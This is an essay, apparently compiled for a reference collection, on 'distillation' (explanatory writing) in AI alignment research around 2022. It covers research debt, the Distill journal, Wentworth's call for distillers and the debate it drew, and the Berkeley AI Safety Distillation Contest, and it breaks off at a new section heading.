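# Distillation in AI alignment research: the 2022 call for explainers and the example of Astral Codex Ten

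## What distillation is and why a research field can run short of it

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, *distillation* means reworking difficult research so that others can understand it with less effort. A *distiller* is someone who mainly does this instead of producing new results. Both words spread through the field in 2022, along with the argument that alignment had more ideas than clear explanations of them, and that this shortage was holding the field back. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *Call For Distillers* (2022), where he rated many technical colleagues "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas for other people.

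Distillation has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it refers to training one model on another model's outputs. This can be confusing in alignment research, where a well-known proposal called iterated distillation and amplification uses the machine-learning sense. Its distillation step trains a system to imitate a human's judgment. Wentworth and the others who called for distillers in 2022 meant only people who explain research.

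### Research debt

The 2022 call for explainers drew on an idea from outside alignment, which Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher known for work on what goes on inside neural networks, and Shan Carter described in *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers take on technical debt when they write code that saves time now but creates more work later. Olah and Carter think researchers do the same when they publish a result and move on before anyone has made it easy to understand, because each newcomer then has to repeat the struggle to understand it. They argue that much of this struggle is avoidable, though people tend to take its length as a sign of how far a field has come.

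Olah and Carter distinguish several forms of research debt, which LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write, reproduces in its entry on distillation. One is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation. Another is undigested ideas, since most ideas start out rough and become much easier to understand once somebody finds the right analogies and language. A third is bad notation, because a field often gets stuck with the first formalism anyone developed. In their example, an object with *extra* electrons counts as negatively charged. The last is noise, the mass of badly explained papers that nobody can filter. Olah and Carter think experts mostly experience the debt as noise.

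Only poor exposition is a writing problem in the ordinary sense. If an idea is undigested, editing every sentence of the paper may not help the reader, because the clearer version of the idea does not exist yet or exists only in somebody's head. Olah and Carter say it is common for some people to have a far more developed version of an idea than anything in print, and that they keep it to themselves partly because journals would not usually accept it.

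### Interpretive labor and what it costs

All of these forms involve what Olah and Carter call *interpretive labor*, the effort of getting an idea across, which the explainer and the audience share. (The phrase is older than their essay, which cites a 2015 piece by Elizabeth Van Nostrand with that title and David Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules*.) An explainer can do nearly all of the work, so that readers hardly notice the idea was difficult, or do the minimum and leave readers to struggle. Olah and Carter define research debt as the interpretive labor that nobody has done.

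It hardly matters who does the work when there is one explainer and one listener, but it matters a great deal when there are many listeners, because the explainer does the work once while each listener has to do it separately. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total.

The essay has a formula for a group whose members all want to understand one another. Let *N* be the number of people, *a* the effort of explaining one's own work, and *b* the effort of understanding one other person's. Each member then spends roughly

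*a* + *bN*

and the group as a whole spends *N* times that, which grows with the square of its size. (Strictly, each person has *N* − 1 colleagues to understand, but the difference is small in a large group.) The interest lies in the trade between the two coefficients: more effort on *a* can buy a lower *b*.

A careful write-up takes its author longer but saves each reader time. Suppose a quick write-up takes 10 hours to write and 5 hours to read, while a careful one takes 40 hours to write and 2 hours to read.

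| People in the group | Hours each, quick write-ups (*a* = 10, *b* = 5) | Hours each, careful write-ups (*a* = 40, *b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 510 | 240 |

Careful writing takes 30 extra hours and saves each colleague 3 hours, so it breaks even at ten people. It wastes time in a group of five, but cuts the total from 51,000 hours to 24,000 in a group of a hundred.

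The same arithmetic limits the size of a field, which is the consequence Olah and Carter care about most. If each person in the example can spare 200 hours a year for this, everyone can follow everyone else's work in a group of up to 38 with quick write-ups, or 80 with careful ones. In larger groups, people cope by specializing, and if research debt keeps accumulating, the field splits into parts whose members cannot easily build on each other's work.

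The formula is a sketch in a footnote, and it has some large gaps. One is that nobody reads everyone's work. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, compiled by a newcomer to AI safety who used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the literature. Reading them all at two hours each would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and the newcomer judged most of them insubstantial. The value of explaining a piece of work therefore depends on how many people will try to understand it. In the example, the careful write-up needs ten readers to save as much effort as it took. Many papers may never have ten serious readers, and a few have thousands, so the formula supports explaining *some* research very well rather than polishing all of it.

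The formula also leaves out the quality of the explanation. It treats *b* as something an author can lower just by spending more hours, but a poor explainer can spend 40 hours and leave readers understanding no more than before. Worse, readers can come away confident in a misunderstanding, and the formula would still give them a low *b* if they finished quickly.

The formula applies to authors who explain their own work. A distiller who explains someone else's must first understand it. With the numbers above, that means 5 hours of reading and 40 of writing, so the distillation saves time overall only after 15 readers, and 5 hours is surely too little to understand a difficult paper well enough to explain it. The explainer also does all the work while readers get all the savings, so a distillation can be clearly worthwhile for a field and still be a bad use of time for any person in it.

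### Why few people do the work

Olah and Carter argue that distillation can't be handed to non-experts to save experts' time. A good explanation usually transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery did, and non-experts lack that understanding. One expert can't clear a field's research debt by writing a textbook either, because a single author doesn't have the energy to rework every idea from scratch.

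At least one good example supports Olah and Carter's view that explaining research takes expertise. *Distill Update 2018*, by the editors of the journal Distill, describes how Gabriel Goh wrote an interactive article on momentum, a standard technique for speeding up the training of models. Goh built a diagram to convey an intuition specialists had about the mathematics, and while building it found places where that intuition was incomplete. Someone hired only to polish the writing would probably not have noticed them. But this is the editors' own account of an article they were proud of, and the explanation was unusually ambitious. Olah and Carter do not discuss whether a modest summary of a modest paper takes the same expertise.

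Olah and Carter argue that experts do little distillation because the work gets too little support and recognition. Lots of people want to do it, they say, but a would-be distiller has no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. They see the underlying problem as colleagues not counting distillation as a real research contribution. Explaining takes the distiller's time and brings little in return, so a researcher with a month to spare does better to spend it on a new result. Olah had received informal support for this kind of writing but thought it too unreliable to build a career on. The two also think some researchers may want their work to look difficult, but they consider this a minor factor. Their account rests on their experience in machine learning, and they allow that other fields may differ.

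### The journal Distill

Distill, the online journal that published the essay, was an attempt to give explanatory work the credit it lacked. Its editors reasoned that if a peer-reviewed journal published explanations, interactive articles and visualizations, their authors could claim them as academic publications.

By August 2018 the journal Distill had published only 12 papers, but more than a million people had visited, and the papers averaged 23 citations each. Producing articles was difficult. Few researchers had the design skills the articles needed, so volunteer editors coached them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were also behind on a prize for explanations and had not yet picked a winner from the 59 submissions, some of which were whole lecture series. The articles took authors a lot of work too. In a blog post about his Distill article, *The Paths Perspective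 on Value Learning* (2020), Sam Greydanus recalls rereading a textbook, spending long stretches at a whiteboard, and deleting the whole draft a couple of times.

In July 2021, *Distill Hiatus* (2021) announced that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. The editors gave burnout as a main reason. They had been mentoring authors whom they might later have to reject, and had spent more than 50 unpaid hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They had also lost faith in the journal's founding idea. They now thought that open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that the journal's status didn't sway conservative ones. They saw the main obstacle to writing such articles as the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill required, rather than the lack of a venue.

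This revises the 2017 diagnosis but doesn't overturn it. The editors said the journal never delivered much credit, so nobody learned what researchers would do if they received credit for explanations. The journal's four years did show that a million readers and a respected venue are not enough to get many explanations written.

The hours Distill articles took are also a high estimate for the kind of work alignment people had in mind. When Berkeley students announced a distillation contest in *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), a commenter suggested Distill as a partner. Another reader pointed out that the journal had always been about very high-quality presentation and visualization more than distillation in the contest's sense. A plain blog post needs no interactive diagrams, but its writer still needs the textbook and the whiteboard.

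### How alignment researchers published around 2021

In March 2022, Lizka recommended Olah and Carter's essay to readers of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *Distillation and research debt*, Lizka (2022) argued that research does good only if the right people understand it, and urged readers to value distillers and consider distillation as a career. This argument had a receptive audience because the alignment field's publishing habits made it very prone to creating research debt.

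Much of the field's thinking appeared as forum posts. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues gathered what they could find of the literature, including 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 23 books. Most of the theoretical work was on the forum. Researchers spread their ideas over several media because it was fast, but Kirchner and colleagues think this speed made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. A forum post can go up the day its author has the idea, which is an advantage in a young field, but it also means that readers get the idea before anyone has had time to clarify it.

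Textbooks might have made up for this, but there were few. Some books on the subject, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, described one author's program. *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the whole field, came out in October 2023. Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, followed in 2024.

It was hard even to find out who was working on what. In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* because, they said, no good source explained it. That was a little harsh, since they list half a dozen earlier overviews, but their own attempt supports the complaint. It took about 75 hours and covers 24 groups and research programs, yet the summary table still has question marks beside the problem that Anthropic, Redwood Research and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were each trying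 to solve. Larsen and Lifland were already in the field, so a student had little chance of finding out.

The most extreme example of raw publication came at the end of 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, released a series of long chat logs. In these *MIRI conversations*, which ran from September to November, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated people from other groups, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. They discussed how hard alignment is and *takeoff speed*, meaning how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MIRI left the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" to give outsiders an unfiltered view. It did add short summaries, and the opening exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky included running notes by Ngo and the moderator, Nate Soares. But readers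 who wanted to follow Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano over takeoff speed still had to piece it together from at least four logs.

Scott Alexander, a pseudonymous American psychiatrist, was one of the people who took on that job. He had written for LessWrong and then for his own widely read blog, Slate Star Codex, and in January 2021 he started its successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). *What is Astral Codex Ten?* lists AI as one of the blog's nine subjects, which also include psychiatry, genetics, economics and politics, so when he wrote about the MIRI logs in 2022, many of his readers had no reason to have opened them.

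## The 2022 call for distillers: the argument, the two roles and the objections

In *Call For Distillers*, published in April 2022, Wentworth wanted people who could read another researcher's mathematics, work out what it meant intuitively and why it was interesting, and explain that to the rest of the field. Alexander had faced a different difficulty with the chat logs he took on, which were long and raw.

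He argues that many technical alignment researchers explain their work badly, and that those who explain it reasonably well have to put a lot of effort into doing so, which delays publication. He concludes that the field has room for people who specialize in explaining.

Wentworth offers one example of the delay, a post of his own about abstraction. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters about a complicated thing and drops the rest. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarizes the motion of its molecules. Wentworth had formalized abstractions as redundant information, which many parts of a system carry at once, and argued that this is equivalent to information that is relevant at a distance. Temperature fits both descriptions, because anyone could estimate it from any sizable portion of the gas, and it is about all that someone across the room could detect of the molecules.

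Wentworth had the rough mathematics about two months before the post came out, and he attributes the delay to the work of explaining it decently. Even then he didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting. The example shows that explaining delayed one result, but he doesn't say how many hours of those two months he spent writing, so we can't tell how much research a distiller would have freed him to do.

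### The two roles

An *independent distiller*, as Wentworth describes the role, explains other people's published work without working for them. The distiller can explain the motivation and intended applications, come up with new examples, find the "key intuitive story" behind an argument, and show how that story relates to the applications. Independent distillers don't need anyone's permission, so skill is the limiting factor. Wentworth thinks few people can invent new examples or reduce a lot of mathematics to its core story.

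Wentworth's example is Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about technical results and arguments in AI safety. Wentworth says the videos are aimed at a somewhat more popular audience than he has in mind, but that people in the field have found them useful.

An *adjunct distiller* works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. An adjunct does much of the same explaining, but also saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. Wentworth thinks an adjunct can speed up the research too, because a good example helps someone still working on the problem. He expects the bottleneck in this role to be finding a researcher to work with. He suggests asking one, which he says works surprisingly well, or first distilling some of the researcher's public work as a demonstration. An adjunct also has to write decent things quickly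 and often, without much perfectionism.

Mark Xu had done this for two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu was doing it as a step towards his own technical research. He expected many others to take that path, but thought people who stayed with distillation would become better at it. Neither of his examples is quite the specialist he was calling for, because Miles was explaining to a wider public and Xu was apparently moving on to research.

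Olah and Carter point out that researchers often have a much better version of an idea in their heads than in print. This makes the difference between the roles matter more, because an adjunct can ask the researcher about the idea, while an independent distiller has only the printed version. But answering questions takes the researcher's time, which the arrangement should save, so Wentworth wants distillers who can do most of the work themselves, both in understanding what the researcher means and in explaining it to readers.

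He was vaguer about who would pay. He suggested that independent distillers write a few good pieces and include them in an application to a grant-maker such as the Long Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. A commenter thought an organization should create the job instead, because employees get mentors, colleagues and some security. In hindsight that looks like the better advice, because the FTX Future Fund ended in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it collapsed. Some such jobs did exist. One reader pointed to an advertisement for what was in effect an adjunct distiller for infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Another reader had tried to learn infra-Bayesianism from the original posts and given up.

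### What one distillation cost

Later in April, Wentworth asked for someone to distill one of his own results, and a volunteer did. The volunteer wanted to convey why anyone whose plan is *Pareto-efficient* will look as though they are maximizing *conditional expected utility*. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other plan does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Maximizing conditional expected utility means choosing whatever has the best average outcome given what one has observed.

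A stallholder who sells umbrellas and sunglasses can illustrate the idea. Each morning the stallholder looks at the sky and decides what to stock. A plan gives one choice for cloudy mornings and another for clear ones. If the plan is Pareto-efficient (and the stallholder may stock some of each), then there is a set of weights on the possible kinds of day for which this plan earns the highest weighted total. Suppose the weights are these:

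| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning | 30 | 10 |
| Clear morning | 10 | 50 |

What the stallholder does on cloudy mornings has no effect on the takings from clear ones, so the best plan has to be best for each sky separately. On cloudy mornings only the top row counts, and rain has 30 of its 40 units of weight. The stallholder therefore chooses as if the chance of rain, given clouds, were

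30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

which is exactly how one calculates a conditional probability. On clear mornings the same calculation gives one chance in six. The stallholder may never have heard of probability, and has only avoided plans that waste money, but acts like someone who updates on the evidence. The result does not make the weights accurate. Someone who stocks umbrellas only under clear skies can also be efficient, with strange beliefs about the weather.

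The volunteer spent about three days on the piece, only two or three hours of it on understanding the mathematics. Wentworth spent roughly two hours on several drafts and conversations. The volunteer was dissatisfied at the end. They felt that the original point was fairly obvious and the explanation far too wordy, and wondered whether Wentworth saw something deep in the result that they did not.

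At eight hours a day, this comes to about 24 hours of the distiller's time and two of the researcher's. Wentworth saves time if he would otherwise have spent more than two hours on an equally good explanation. He probably would have, given how long the abstraction post took him, but this is only one case and the figures are the volunteer's own estimate. The mathematics took about a tenth of the 24 hours, though a reader might expect it to be the hard part.

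The volunteer's doubt about depth also raises the problem of motivation, which is the first item on Wentworth's list for an independent distiller but is hard for a distiller to supply. Wentworth admitted that he had not yet written a good account of why his own result on abstraction was interesting. If the author hasn't explained that, a distiller can read every line of the proof and still not find it. The volunteer similarly thought that many of the most valuable distillations would probably come from talking to researchers about things they were too busy to write up. They also thought Wentworth was the wrong person to start with, because he already wrote better than most alignment researchers. Christiano's famously opaque blog posts seemed a better target.

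### Whether distilling is a separate job

Several readers of the call doubted that explaining could be separated from research. A commenter who did alignment research pointed out that researchers also read something, feel confused and eventually feel less confused, though they may not write up how that happened. Someone who sets out only to explain a paper may also discover that it contains a mistake or is wrong altogether, which is original research.

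This commenter wanted researchers to consider pausing their own work to write better explanations, even if it slowed them down. They had spent much of the previous five months doing so and suspected they had learned more from writing the explanations than anyone would learn from reading them. If that is typical, part of Wentworth's two-month delay was itself research, and he would have learned less if a distiller had done the writing for him. Gabriel Goh's experience with the momentum article fits this view, since drawing the diagram exposed gaps in the specialists' intuition.

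In another case, a researcher who worked through Wentworth's claims in order to restate them came to think Wentworth had missed something. The researcher's first few attempts to tell him were too abstract to get the point across. He understood it only after the researcher had done the work of distilling, and then he seemed to change his mind on the spot.

The best reply is that two jobs can overlap and still be worth dividing. One commenter thought that a fairly large number of people wanted to do alignment research but would never be very good at it, and that many of them might do more good as distillers. That could be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Olah and Carter's view that a good explanation takes about as much understanding as the discovery did. The commenter's argument is most convincing for results like the stallholder's, where a capable outsider can learn the mathematics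 in an afternoon and the hard part is the writing, and less convincing for a result that only three people understand.

A mathematician raised a harder problem for the division of labor. Researchers who expect somebody else to explain their work may stop explaining it themselves. The mathematician had worked in two branches of geometry with different customs. In arithmetic geometry, authors have to explain themselves thoroughly. In enumerative geometry, poor and incomplete explanations are standard, which sometimes lets people move faster but leaves gaps in the foundations that later cause a lot of pain. Authors also miss critical points because they never write the details down. The mathematician conceded that this was mainly a complaint about rigor, which is distinct from clear explanation, though the two often go together. Wentworth doesn't propose that researchers write less carefully,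 but an author could easily take his argument that explaining delays publication as permission to do so.

Commenters also discussed the risk to a distiller's reputation. One had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of aging in livelier language, crediting the author for the ideas and the structure. When they described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it stealing and said that anyone considering it was unfit for graduate school. Another commenter found it hard to believe that academics in general would react this way, since they usually like it when people try to understand their work, and thought one sentence at the top naming the source would satisfy nearly all of them. The first commenter's Reddit post had also opened with a plan to "publish" the rewrite, which many readers took to mean in a journal. That word may explain much of the hostility,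 but the episode still shows that a rewrite of a single source is not an established form like the book review or the survey article, which could reasonably worry a young researcher.

### What there is to distill

carboniferous_umbraculum, a commenter with a mathematical background, questioned what a distiller would be working on. The call seemed to treat alignment as mathematics or a hard science, where the standard unit is an original theorem or result. Its author may have written it up poorly, but nobody can argue with it much. Conceptual alignment work looked to carboniferous_umbraculum more like a long, messy conversation, in which people start from different assumptions and make arguments, counter-arguments and retractions across blogs, papers and talks. In that setting it is much less clear what distilling would be, or how it would differ from joining in.

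This objection is easy to answer when it is aimed at *Call For Distillers*, because Wentworth meant mathematics. The first two skills he lists are coming up with intuitive examples for mathematical arguments and finding the core story in them. The stallholder result has a beginning and an end, and a reader can check whether the explanation matches the proof. The objection is much stronger against the wider movement for distillation, because a lot of what confused newcomers to alignment was not mathematics of this kind.

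Distillers can try to cover a wider body of material. In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that one of the best distillations in alignment was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Most people would call it original research, but the commenter reasoned that many people in alignment already used its main ideas, and the paper gathered them and made them explicit. If that counts as distillation, almost any clear theoretical paper might. Another reader, responding to a similarly broad use of the word, called it "hopelessly stretched" and asked how distillation now differed from conceptual research by someone who tries hard to be understood.

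The comments under the call contain an example of a subject for distillation that falls between a theorem and a whole field, namely a dispute. A reader remarked on the timing of Scott Alexander's new post about the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano over takeoff speed, and praised him. Alexander replied that he planned to go through most of the MIRI conversations, slowly enough not to scare off readers who didn't want much AI. The dispute has two sides and a written record, so an explainer has something definite to work on, but there is no proof against which anyone could check the result. The explainer has to decide what the disagreement is about, and the participants might not agree on that either.

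### Distillation or dilution

Some objections concerned the name. One researcher, who was looking for distillers and happy to pay them, thought people often needed something closer to "dilution & blending". This researcher could often give the core of an idea in a few sentences, but they required steps that were too large for readers or knowledge that readers didn't have. Another commenter made the same objection, pointing out that in chemistry, distilling removes everything except a concentrated essence. A dense proof with hardly any English in it is already concentrated, and a good explanation of it adds examples, pictures and stories, and may explain the same point several times.

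Defenders of the word replied that a distiller removes the jargon and leaves the main ideas. They also found the proposed substitute, "pedagogy", too broad, because it covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break. Their first point is fair for a long paper with one good idea. But the critics seem right about the work Wentworth describes, because there a distiller adds new examples, motivation and a link to applications.

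The choice of word could affect what people write. Someone who thinks of the task as shortening may keep the conclusion and drop the steps the reader was missing, while someone who thinks of it as dilution may go on too long, as the volunteer who explained Wentworth's decision result felt they had. One commenter suggested sitting beside someone from the intended audience and having them think aloud as they read the draft. The writer would quickly notice a missing step or an unnecessary one.

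### Whether explanation was the bottleneck

Wentworth originally saw "a lot of potential space in the field" for people skilled at explanation. He based this on his general impression of his colleagues and the delay to his own post. People soon made the stronger claim that explanation was a bottleneck, limiting how fast the whole field of alignment research could progress.

There were other signs of a shortage. Researchers offered to pay for explanations, readers named work they had failed to understand, and the LessWrong moderator who chose the call for special promotion had often told people the same thing. These signs suggest that people wanted more explanations than they had, but they don't show whether research would have gone much faster with them. One useful test would be whether other researchers build on a result sooner after somebody explains it well, but Wentworth offers no such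 comparison.

*The benefits of distillation in research* goes further and claims that distillation multiplies a field's progress by reducing duplicated work, helping researchers reach the right question faster and letting newcomers contribute sooner. These mechanisms are plausible, but the chart of distillation speeding up research depicts only what its author expects, and the author admits "shallow confidence" in it.

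The appeal still spread to effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, when Julian Hazell published *Another call for EA distillers* in August 2022. Much of that movement's research, such as its work on global poverty or animal welfare, has little to do with the kind of mathematics Wentworth was writing about. The delay to a post about abstraction doesn't show that explanations are scarce in effective altruism, so a call for distillers there needs its own evidence.

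A second possible bottleneck is skill at explaining. Wentworth's call would help most if capable explainers already existed and only needed encouragement, which a critic disputed in May 2022. The critic observed that bright high-school students write terrible proofs and terrible explanations. A university course will reliably teach them to write decent proofs, but no course reliably does the same for explanations, because hardly anyone knows how to produce good ones on purpose. If so, encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations. The critic wanted people to study explanation as a science and find out what makes it work. Another alignment researcher strongly agreed, and said that most of the distillations they had seen, including a fair number of their own, had been useful to the writer as an exercise but useless to almost everyone else.

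Wentworth broadly accepted the criticism. He said the call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but he didn't think it had addressed the main bottleneck to getting more good distillations. He was more hopeful than the critic about funding, because explanations are public and people with less expertise than the author can read them, so funders should find it unusually easy to spot the few people who are good at writing them. He warned that readers may think they have understood an explanation when they haven't, but he thought they could mostly avoid this by applying what they had learned.

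However, he was not going to pay for distillations of his own work. He didn't want the administrative overhead, and he pointed out that such explanations were for everyone except him, so other people were well placed to fund them.

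## Prizes for explanations: the Berkeley contest and others

Within weeks of Wentworth's call in April 2022, EA UC Berkeley, the university's effective altruism group, opened an AI Safety Distillation Contest with a top prize of $2,500. Funding a prize is easier than funding a salary because the funder pays only for finished work and doesn't have to guess in advance who can write. Judges still have to decide which explanations are good. Wentworth expected that to be fairly easy, and the contest was an early chance to test this.

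### The rules

Each entrant picked a piece of alignment research that needed a clearer explanation, said which parts they would cover, and explained them with at least one new example or application. In *Calling for Student Submissions*, the organizer advised entrants to tackle the most confusing part of the original and to read related work so they could show how the two were connected. The organizer gave Holden Karnofsky's guide to his long series of posts and Scott Alexander's posts on complicated dialogues as examples to follow.

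The recommended reading list included Richard Ngo's series *AGI Safety from First Principles*, the paper on learned optimization by Hubinger and colleagues, several of Wentworth's posts, and a technical report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. Students could choose something else, but the judges might then decide that the original was already clear enough.

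The organizer's first two stated aims for the contest were to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment and to involve students who were already interested. Useful explanations came third, listed only as a possible benefit. These aims explain why only students could enter. When someone asked about independent researchers and self-taught people, the organizer said no, because the contest was meant to build up university groups. Graduate students could enter, but the advertising didn't mention them, in case that intimidated undergraduates.

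Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 221* advertised the Berkeley contest as an "undergraduate" one, and a master's student asked whether they were eligible. One commenter expected the blog's readers to send in more good entries than there were prizes. That probably didn't happen, because ACX came last among the sources that entrants from outside Berkeley mentioned, behind digital advertising, local student groups, friends and announcements in class.

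### What it cost

After 165 people registered interest, the organizer received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates and superseded versions. Seventeen of the 48 won prizes totaling $9,000: $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, six awards of $500 (one to Callum McDougall of Cambridge) and nine of $250.

The organizer spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and other people spent about 70 more on advertising, fundraising and judging. Each prize-winning explanation therefore required only about $530 and eight or nine hours of work by the organizer and these helpers.

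The students' own time is missing from this sum. The organizer asked entrants in the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* how many hours they had spent that they would not have spent without the contest, but the published results don't include the answers. As a rough estimate, if each entry took 24 hours, about as long as the volunteer spent on Wentworth's decision result, the 48 entries would have taken 1,152 hours. That is roughly eight times what the organizer and helpers put in, and the prize money would come to less than $8 an hour. A contest looks cheap to a funder partly because the entrants, including those who win nothing, put in most of the hours. Students may not mind, since they learn something by entering, but someone trying to make a living from distillation would.

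### How the scoring worked

Five judges, who all worked in alignment, divided the entries so that two judges read each one. They gave points for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They also gave an overall rating out of ten, independent of those criteria, and could add unlimited "X-Factor" points for merits the criteria had missed. The original announcement also listed rigor as a criterion, but the organizer's later account does not.

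Some judges are more generous than others, so the organizer divided each score by that judge's average. A score of 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above 1 with both judges, more than the planned number of prizes, and most of the remaining comparison was among these. The organizer ranked their adjusted scores from highest to lowest and added each entry's two ranks, and the entry with the lowest total won.

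Here is how this works for three invented entries. One judge's scores average 40 and the other's average 60, including scores for all the weaker entries they also read.

| Entry | First judge | Adjusted | Second judge | Adjusted | Places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 64 | 1.60 | 66 | 1.10 | 1 + 6 | 7 |
| Y | 52 | 1.30 | 75 | 1.25 | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| Z | 48 | 1.20 | 69 | 1.15 | 4 + 5 | 9 |

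Entry Y wins, even though X has more points and a higher average adjusted score. The first judge loved X, but first place counts the same however large the lead. The method therefore favors an explanation that both judges like over one that delights a single judge. That is sensible if the goal is to avoid choosing an embarrassing winner, but less so if the best explanations are unusual. The organizer did check entries the judges disagreed on, and one of them received $500 after an error turned up in its recorded scores.

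Dividing by a judge's average corrects for how generous the judge is, but not for how widely the judge spreads scores. A judge whose scores run from 20 to 60 around an average of 40 can give a favorite up to 1.5, while a judge who stays between 36 and 44 can't go above 1.1, so the first judge has more influence over the top places. The unlimited bonus can also lower the adjusted scores of other entries. If a judge with 20 entries averaging 40 gives one of them 60 extra points, the average rises to 43. Another entry with 42 points then falls from 1.05 to 0.98 and off the shortlist, even though the judge's opinion of it hasn't changed. The method also assumes that each judge received entries of equal average quality.

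A commenter on the announcement had a more basic worry, that a distillation could look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only someone in the field would catch. Using judges from the field was a good answer to this. But even if the helpers had spent all 70 of their hours judging, two readings of each of the 48 entries would have averaged under 45 minutes per reading. That is enough time to tell whether a piece is well written, but probably not to check it against a long technical source.

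Expert judges already understand the subject, so they can only guess whether a newcomer would follow the explanation. Asking a few people from the intended audience to read the entries and answer questions about them would have given the organizer better evidence of accessibility than any expert's score.

### The winning entry

Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won with *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains a research program that Wentworth had proposed in *Selection Theorems* (2021). (Second prize went to Gabriel Wu of Harvard, for an explanation of a paper on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it.)

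A *selection theorem* is a result about what kinds of agent an environment favors. The environment might be a market that bankrupts bad traders, or a researcher who keeps some designs and scraps others. Wentworth wanted theorems about an agent's *type signature*. In programming, a type signature describes the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same type signature, because each takes a number and returns a number.

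*Selection Theorems* opens with a list of answers to one of Wentworth's questions, which is what a goal takes as its input. Some theorems apply goals to the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often apply them to states of the world or sequences of states, and human goals seem to be about things in people's own models of the world. This is a good summary for readers who already know all of that work, but others can read it and have no idea why the choice matters.

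Khoja explains it with two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A thinks a room is cleanest when the floor is mopped and polished, but once the polish is on, it thinks the room would be cleaner without it. So it keeps applying polish and taking it off. Robot B mops, polishes and goes on to the next room.

If B's goal gives a mopped floor 1 point and a polished floor 2, B prefers the polished floor whatever room it is standing in, so it polishes and stops. A's ranking depends on the current state of the floor. It ranks polished higher while the floor is bare, and bare higher once the floor has polish on it. No fixed pair of numbers could produce this behavior, since each number would have to be larger than the other. An owner who keeps testing robots and keeps the ones that clean best will end up with robots built more like B, which is the sort of conclusion a selection theorem is meant to prove.

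The same robots illustrate other parts of a type signature. When someone holds a photograph of a different room in front of A's camera, A acts as if it were in that room, because its model of the world is only what it currently sees. Khoja points out that this model would be fine for Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything there is to know, so whether a design is good depends on the environment. A third robot gives orders in English instead of moving its motors, so it stands next to the mop repeating "pick up mop."

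Khoja's piece covers less than Wentworth's. It works through one family of selection theorems, listing the assumptions before the conclusion, and refers readers to Wentworth for advice on finding new theorems. When another researcher mentioned a post about the type signatures of goals, Wentworth said it explained the idea much better than the "rather half-baked sketch" in his original piece.

A commenter said Khoja's piece was probably the best-written contest entry they had seen so far, then corrected a point in it. Khoja had traced A's trouble to a goal that takes the current state of the room as input. The commenter replied that B's goal probably takes the state of the room as input too, and turns it into a number that B tries to increase. A has no such number. Another reader thought Khoja's wording was defensible because it referred only to the part of A that contains its goal. This is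 the kind of subtle problem that the worried commenter had in mind, and it appeared in the winning entry. It did little harm, though, because the robots still give readers the right intuition, as the commenter who corrected it said.

### Explanations or recruits

After the contest, the organizer asked Wentworth for feedback, and he judged the winner to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a program that trains newcomers in alignment research under experienced mentors. The organizer took this as a sign that the contest could identify potential researchers to some degree, though one winner can't establish that, especially without knowing how ready the lower-placed entrants were. Some further evidence is that most of the five entries from Berkeley came from students who had never had any contact with the group, and one of these newcomers won $500. People also asked the organizer for the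 winners' names to invite them to events.

The contest was probably more useful for finding people than for producing explanations. The only evidence about readers is that the organizer, who had not studied computer science, and a couple of other people found the entries helpful. The organizer defended the contest mostly as recruitment, arguing that the hours were well spent if it led a few more people into AI safety.

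Explanation contests are a fair way to look for future researchers, and a good test of them, because writing a decent explanation requires working through somebody else's ideas. Contests for original work were also used to find researchers. When the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207* described the contest as "secretly" a way to get people learning about the center's ideas and see who might be a good fit.

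However, a contest does little to relieve a shortage of distillers when its best outcome is that the winner writes one good explanation and then leaves to do research.

### Prizes for a wider public

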